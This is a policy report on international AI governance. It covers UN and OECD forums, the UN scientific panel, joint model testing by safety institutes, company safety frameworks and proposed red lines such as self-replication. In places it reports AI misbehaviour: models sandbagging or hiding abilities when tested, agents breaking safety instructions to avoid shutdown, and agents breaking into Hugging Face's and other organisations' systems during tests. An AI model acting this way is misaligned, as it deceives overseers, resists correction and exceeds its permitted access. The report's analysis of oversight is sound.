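| OECD and GPAI | 38 OECD members, plus others in GPAI | AI Principles not binding | Data, incident definitions, company reports |
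| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Binding on parties once in force | Human rights; not defence or most research |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | General principles |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, none from the G7 or EU | Treaty creates the body but sets no limits on AI | A stated aim; civilian AI only |

### Is it a problem that there are so many?

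Li Qiang said global AI governance was "still fragmented" when he proposed WAICO, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*, though WAICO itself added another body. In about six weeks of summer 2026, governments could attend the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit, the Shanghai conference and a round of Asia-Pacific ministerial meetings. Governments with only a handful of AI officials have to choose among these, while a large foreign ministry can staff them all.

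Defenders of the present arrangement argue that nobody yet knows which rules for AI work, so it is better to try several at once. If one forum stalls, the others can continue, and good ideas can spread between them. The G20 adopted principles that the OECD had written, and the OECD runs the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. Neither the OECD nor the G7 had to wait for every country to agree. A single organisation of all countries might have blocked both efforts, or weakened them until no country objected.

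Critics reply that when there are several forums, a government can choose the least demanding one and still claim to cooperate internationally. Participation figures and the American record are consistent with this. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that required nothing of them, whereas the only treaty with legal obligations on the use of AI has 21 signatories and one ratification. The United States signed the European convention in 2024 without ratifying it, refused the Paris statement in 2025 and accepted the New Delhi text in 2026.

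These facts do not show that the number of forums is to blame, because there is little sign that governments would accept strict rules if the weaker alternatives disappeared. Without the summits, the United States would still face domestic opposition to international rules on AI, and China would still be outside the Council of Europe. No forum currently sets burdensome limits on frontier AI, so states have no such limits to escape by switching forums.

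The critics' argument becomes much stronger once a forum attaches conditions to something valuable. Suppose a group of states supplied AI chips or access to its best models only to countries that accepted safety inspections. A government that disliked the inspections might find a supplier with fewer conditions. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, ranked among the top three on one index and cost much less to run than the leading American models. With such alternatives available, the group would have to relax its conditions or get China to adopt similar ones.

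The UN Dialogue, the Council of Europe's convention and WAICO all exclude military AI, so having many forums does not close that gap.

States also need to be able to move freely between forums if they are to experiment, and American policy may soon make this harder. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Washington has since drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they cannot belong to both the American and Chinese camps, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Many governments have so far avoided a clear choice. Seven of the 11 BRICS members signed the WAICO agreement, but India, which hosted the 2026 BRICS summit, did not, and the leaders' declaration did not mention WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.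 Sytnik points out that this broke no rule, since WAICO's agreement permits dual membership and the American warning is still a draft. If Washington sends the letter and enforces it, Kazakhstan would have to leave one of the two groups, and they would lose one of the few members that could carry ideas between them.

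## Who supplies the facts that governments share?

Governments cannot agree on limits for AI until they roughly agree on what it can do and what could go wrong. As in the earlier example of two rival states, how much checking an agreement needs depends on how valuable a government thinks a secret lead would be. Two governments relying on different evidence could therefore want very different inspections. Shared evidence can settle narrower disputes, such as whether a model helps novices make a weapon, but not how valuable a lead is. Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, a speech to the UN's new scientific panel, described the aim as moving from competing claims to shared facts.

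Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Without outside help, they depend on the companies that sell the models or on those companies' home governments. The panel and the separate group of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* review published research for these countries. A network of government institutes also runs its own tests.

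### How the UN panel works

The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in the same resolution, and the panel reports to the Dialogue every year. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's statement *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The American scientists serve even though their government voted against the panel. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate.

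Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. The panel had little time for its first report. It met online in March, gathered in Madrid for three days in April and held more than 60 online meetings before publishing on 1 July, less than a week before the Dialogue.

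The panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI without recommending policies, and it runs no experiments. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the report's findings as "independently verified", but the panel's members had reviewed other people's research without replicating it.

### What the panel found

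The panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At the launch, Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

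Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. A model may have seen the test answers in training. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and could then hide a dangerous ability, either on a person's instructions or on their own. If states agreed to ban models that showed a certain ability in a test, a government could cheat by having its model underperform.

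The panel sees a larger problem with AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. Nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory experiments some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Governments need evidence before they make costly decisions, but by the time the evidence arrives, it may be too late to act. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma.

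The panel also found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but it could not say how large the danger is. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found only limited evidence on whether they work.

Like the Dialogue, the panel covers only civilian AI, so its report also leaves out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Rival governments therefore have no shared assessment of the uses of AI they probably fear most from each other.

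### The Hugging Face brief

During a test in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, the first of the short studies it can issue between annual reports. The incident combined three conditions, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal (one that the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

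The panel offered two interpretations. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal doing so. Better security would deal with the first problem, but the second might require developers to change how they train models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

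The brief may be more useful than the longer report in dealings between governments. After an accident at an American company, it gave foreign governments an account that came from neither the company nor the US government, and the panel that produced it has Chinese and Russian members. But it was an advance, unedited version, and such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

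The day the brief came out, several panel members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". That may be good advice, but her employer builds frontier models, and critics of the panel want readers to know enough to weigh such ties.

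### Is the panel independent?

Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ties to governments have also caused concern. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the members and expressed serious reservations about Russia's nominee, alleging links to a state-owned bank, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Excluding everyone with a connection to industry would deprive the panel of expertise, because companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and employ many of the people who understand them.

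Disclosing panel members' interests would have fewer drawbacks than excluding people who have conflicts. In March, Guterres told the panel that conflict-of-interest safeguards would protect its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of undue influence. They want the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and to have a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.

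They also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet bases its claims about progress heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them. This criticism is only partly fair. The main charts use data from Epoch AI and METR, research groups that do not sell frontier models. But outside groups can usually test only what developers make available. Some of the panel's figures are also hard for anyone outside the companies to check, such as the share of developers' new code that AI writes (reportedly 75%).

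For negotiators, the most serious complaint is that the panel played down disagreement. Its mandate is to document disputes as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. If the Chinese and American members disagreed about loss of control, a delegate would want to know before drafting a treaty on it. In February, Britain had asked the panel to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. The first report did neither, perhaps because the panel had only three months to write it, but the deadline will be a weaker excuse for the next report, which is due for the Dialogue in May 2027.

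The panel's definition of AI is also disputed. It describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this omits the people who build and train the systems, and fears that policies based on the report will omit them too. He concedes that the panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

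### Lessons from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives them a chance to weaken the findings, but it also makes the findings harder to dismiss in later negotiations because each government has already accepted the wording.

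The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI changes too fast for such a long cycle. If the length of the tasks AI can handle kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double at least ten times in six years. The AI panel instead reports every year, and its members had full discretion over the content of the first report.

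The panel's independence was a political choice. When governments negotiated its design, developing countries wanted a way for states to give it some guidance, and richer countries firmly opposed this. As a result, no government has committed itself to the findings. The United States, which called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, can ignore what the panel publishes without contradicting anything the country has signed.

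The panel may also be less separate from the UN than governments intended. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, but Gill, who heads that office, coordinates it. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two because the office has its own policy aims. The panel already has some protection, since the staff who help draft and edit its report answer to the panel on content.

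### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that attended the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. After an interim version in 2024, the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second followed on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, and neither does the UN panel.

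The experts also publish shorter updates between editions. One from November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with a framework for managing AI risks more than doubled that year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

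The safety report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how people can manage them, while the UN panel also covers farming, jobs, languages and childhood. This narrower focus makes the safety report the more natural reference for officials drafting a rule on frontier models. However, the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, which gives the panel a stronger claim to speak to every country. A country that had no say in the safety report may find the panel's findings easier to trust.

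However, the two reports are not independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the safety report for several of its claims, including the evidence dilemma. This overlap usefully makes it harder for governments to pick whichever report suits them. But if Bengio and his colleagues have misjudged a risk, both reports may contain the same mistake.

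### The network of safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

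The new name leaves out "safety", as the names of the AI summits have since Seoul. It does describe much of what the members were already doing, which was to find out how to test models reliably. They later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. (UK AISI is the British institute.)

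The members have run three joint testing exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks and languages | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | One: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages | Scores depended on the testing method |
| Safety across languages, February 2025 | Nine | Two with downloadable weights | Over 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Best pass rates about 99% |
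| Agents: data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Seven | Two as agents, two as judges | About 1,500 tasks in nine languages | Best pass rates about 57% and 35% |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Six | Two open-source models | Two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode | The best settings differed between models |

Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes a pilot in which testers ran the same model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared their methods. Because the model stayed the same, differences in the scores pointed to the testers' methods. The testers had to settle many details that a treaty would probably leave out, such as how to word questions and mark answers.

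The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, because refusing a dangerous request in English offers little protection if the model answers the same request in Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

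The third exercise tested agents instead of conversations, which made scoring much harder. In the part on data leaks and fraud, models had about 1,200 software tools, and other models judged whether they had behaved safely. Human reviewers checked the verdicts. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge model disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the judge models were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

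Errors of this size could reverse a conclusion. Suppose human reviewers would pass a model on 40% of tasks, and an AI judge disagrees with them on 25% of tasks. The judge's pass rate would still be 40% if its wrong passes and wrong fails were equal in number, but it would be 65% if every error were a wrong pass. A model that fails most tasks would then appear to pass most of them. The institutes concluded that AI judges could not yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do. Large tests therefore still need people to review them, which is expensive, particularly in languages with few qualified reviewers.

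UK AISI treats the drop from 99% to 57% as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe. The drop does not prove that agents are less safe than chatbots, because the two exercises used different models, tasks and amounts of data. The comparison between languages was also inconclusive. Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but weaker in some cases.

In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes began with identical settings and then each varied some of them. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the text that a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test software affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed,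 so the institutes may have underestimated the models. The institutes tested only two models, and the statistics were weak.

Two institutes can compare their scores only if they have used the same tasks, settings and scoring rules, and even then they need to read the records of what the model did. A rule such as "No model may score above 50% on a hacking test" would leave a government free to choose settings under which its own model did badly. A limit on attempts or tokens that was adequate for the models of 2025 could also hide what a more capable model can do. An agreement would therefore have to specify the whole test procedure and provide for regular revisions.

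The United States helped to found the network and lead the pilot, but UK AISI and the Australian government do not list it among the participants in the second and third exercises. China is outside the network. The institutes have therefore worked out most of their common methods without the two governments whose agreement would matter most, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models.

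## Which safety norms have been agreed, and are they kept?

Governments and companies have agreed on several safety norms for frontier AI since 2023. Judging by the institutes' joint tests, none is nearly detailed enough for two laboratories to apply it in the same way, and the main ones are voluntary. These range from a declaration that a government could hardly break to an American pledge with deadlines. Researchers have begun to check how well companies keep such promises.

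### What governments and companies have promised

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, November 2023), governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to developing policies that may differ from country to country. The declaration contains no threshold, test or limit. Its few checkable promises were to meet again in 2024 and to support an inclusive international network of safety research. Governments met again in Seoul, and some of them founded a network of safety institutes, though without China.

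At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government gave the example of a model that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The statement from the next summit, in Paris, set no such thresholds.

Companies made more specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text. Each company promised to:

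- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- hold back a model entirely, in the extreme case, if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold;
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit of February 2025, and give public reasons for any later change of approach.

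The third promise is the strongest in any of these texts, because keeping it would sometimes require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one stops when a model gives a novice real help with a weapon and the other stops only when a model can outdo an expert.

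The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI, on matters such as risk management, security and transparency. Its distinctive feature is the OECD's reporting framework, a common questionnaire that opened in February 2025. Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) describes an OECD analysis of 20 reports that found wide variation, partly because the questionnaire gave respondents so much freedom. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) were more positive, finding that preparing a report was useful to companies internally as well as externally.

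Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The reports are better evidence of openness than of safety, because a company with poor safeguards could complete the questionnaire by describing them accurately.

The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and have an internal team check that the monitoring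 works. An outside auditor will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive all their reports.

The companies also promised that their models would not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. The promise followed the break-in at Hugging Face and several other incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

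The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
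| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The accord sets no date for the auditors' own work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose an auditor and a method that suit it, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The accord is more precise than the Seoul commitments about who will check a model, but it does not include their promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

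Enforcement is equally unsettled. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expects the companies to police themselves. But Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. Nothing the administration had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

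### What the United States and China have said about human control

Most of the promises above concern companies and civilian products. On military AI, the United States and China have made only a few short statements about keeping people in charge, and some of these were just remarks by officials.

| Occasion | Statement | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
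| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two countries need some "joint guardrails" on AI | President Trump's remarks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks |

The Lima statement, by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, has the firmest basis because each government put it in writing, although they did not sign a joint text. It covers only human control over the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning and no way to check it would still count as being in control under this wording.

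The Shenzhen statements cover more but have a weaker basis. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Bessent's version would also be hard to apply literally, because navies have long used ship defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. A written text would have to specify whether a commander who switches on such a system has taken part in the decision.

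Vague statements can still be useful. If both leaders have publicly endorsed human control, their officials can use that as a starting point for negotiations, and a general who wants to automate a launch decision has to argue against the president's stated position. But neither government can check what the other has built into its command systems, and the two accounts of Shenzhen differ on what was promised.

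### Have companies kept their word?

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept their promise to publish a safety framework, which is the easiest of the commitments to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung. It adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

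Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, then scored the contents of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could write much better frameworks using only existing practices.

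The frameworks are weakest in the parts that matter most for international rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" without conditions an outsider could check. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Some companies also judge risk by comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models rivals have already released. If one developer lowers its standards, others with such a clause can follow without breaking their own rules.

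The researchers scored companies' documents, not their conduct, against SaferAI's criteria, which are much stricter than the Seoul text. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. A careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a short document. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

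Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version from the 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of successive versions, tracing 710 commitments. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes for which the answer is no:

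silent revision rate = (unmentioned changes + partly mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes

The eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed contained 392 changes. The companies did not mention 118 of these (30%) and only partly mentioned another 134, so 252 (64%) were not fully mentioned.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, applied to a model that could speed up AI research substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement of that version described the capability levels as "sharpened".

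Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. By the strict measure, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Many of these judgements are open to dispute because AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, no other person coded the texts independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

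In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain changes to their safety frameworks publicly. Zhu found that xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of what had changed, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length, but its account omitted or only partly mentioned 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. The explanation satisfies one Seoul promise, but dropping the commitment weakens another, the promise to hold back a model that no safeguard can make safe.

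The best evidence of whether companies keep their safety promises comes from an older set of eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each company against public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, met 13%.

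Security was the weak point, since 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%. The low scores may be misleading, since some companies may have had good security they chose not to describe, and several hardly develop models of their own. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, is also misleading, because half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies passed automatically.

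Wang and colleagues could not tell which good practices the pledges had caused. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average and the second group 45%, but the first group may have been doing more before it signed. Wang and colleagues mainly recommended requiring companies to report within a set period, such as six months, on what they had done. The new accord has deadlines for hiring auditors but none for reporting to the public.

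An outside review could fill part of the gap. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to conduct one. The first is to grade each promise as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to turn the promises into specific controls and check those, as auditors do in finance. The third is to rate how mature the company's processes are. If the accord's six signatories chose different approaches, nobody could compare the results.

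These studies score companies. Governments' promises are harder to score because they contain little that can be measured. The pledge to develop shared thresholds is an exception, but the available evidence suggests that governments have not fulfilled it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites a METR review that found no common threshold for a dangerous capability across companies' policies. The paper also points out that laboratories do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum.

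### The call for red lines

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. The Seoul commitments leave companies to set their own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on common ones, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 70 organisations back it, according to i-HLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists among the signatories the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, several former heads of state and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

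The proposals cover what people do with AI, such as impersonating someone, and what AI systems do themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists six areas on which the campaign reports agreement across its workshops: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons.

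National laws have limited overlap with this list. In the 20 jurisdictions the study examined, legislators mostly banned particular uses of AI, whereas the international debate is largely about capabilities that a developer would have to rule out before releasing a model. The study found only one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capability. The outright bans in the EU's AI Act also apply to uses, specifically those it classes as an unacceptable risk.

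Supporters of red lines for AI model them on the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes this comparison but notes that the thresholds proposed for AI are still largely qualitative. Self-replication shows why they are hard to make precise. In AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese and Western scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a behavioural red line.

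Almost every word of "uncontrolled self-replication" needs a definition before an inspector can use it:

- *Self.* An exact copy of the weights clearly counts. A smaller model trained on the original's outputs might be nearly as dangerous, but it is a different model.
- *Replication.* Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, so a rule has to separate this from a model spreading by its own efforts.
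- *Uncontrolled.* Somebody has to give permission, and the rule must name who. If a developer's approval is enough, a government could authorise a self-spreading cyberweapon without crossing the line.
- *Able to, or does.* A ban on the act applies only after a model has escaped. A ban on the ability applies earlier but depends on a test that the model might deliberately fail.

A testable version might be that a model crosses the line if, in a sealed test network and with a fixed budget, it copies its weights to a machine it has no permission to use and keeps the copy running for a day. The testers must still decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 5% for about 300. Such a model would usually pass a test with a few dozen runs, although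 users might run it millions of times a day.

Regulators could instead set a tripwire that models would reach before they can replicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks the ability to replicate into parts and reports that models could already set up cloud servers, write code that spreads itself and copy out their own weights when security was simple. They could not yet sustain long projects. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, whereas replication probably requires work lasting weeks.

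If task length keeps doubling every four to seven months, the pace the UN panel cited, models would reach a tripwire set at 40-hour tasks between about the start of 2027 and the start of 2028. They would reach one set at 160-hour tasks 8 to 14 months later. Negotiators choosing between the two would be arguing about roughly a year of unrestricted development, with little evidence about which figure matches the danger.

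In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines work. They identified a "specification problem": the more exact a threshold becomes, the less closely it matches the real risk. The sealed-network rule above would miss a model that persuades an employee to copy it, or one that needs two weeks to get out. Some interviewees feared that early red lines would hold back beneficial work. But one former researcher at a frontier laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Rivals who do not trust each other's judgement may prefer a crude rule for that reason.

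Breaking into computer systems is also on the World Economic Forum's list, and in 2026 models from at least two American companies did it during tests. Nobody at those companies appears to have intended it. A treaty with this red line would need to provide for accidents, since treating each one as a violation would discourage companies from reporting them.

### Do voluntary norms become law?

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try out a practice before legislators require it. Safety frameworks followed this path. Companies promised them in Seoul in May 2024, and on 1 January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act began to require large developers to publish one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined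 up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, review it at least once a year and send any update within five business days.

Much of the Seoul promise remained voluntary in California, however. The law requires companies to publish their thresholds but doesn't set them, so a company can lower its standard if it explains why. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. Zhu also found no improvement in openness. The strict silent revision rate was 60% in three revisions before the law and 67% in five after it, but there were too few revisions to show a trend. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list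 every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

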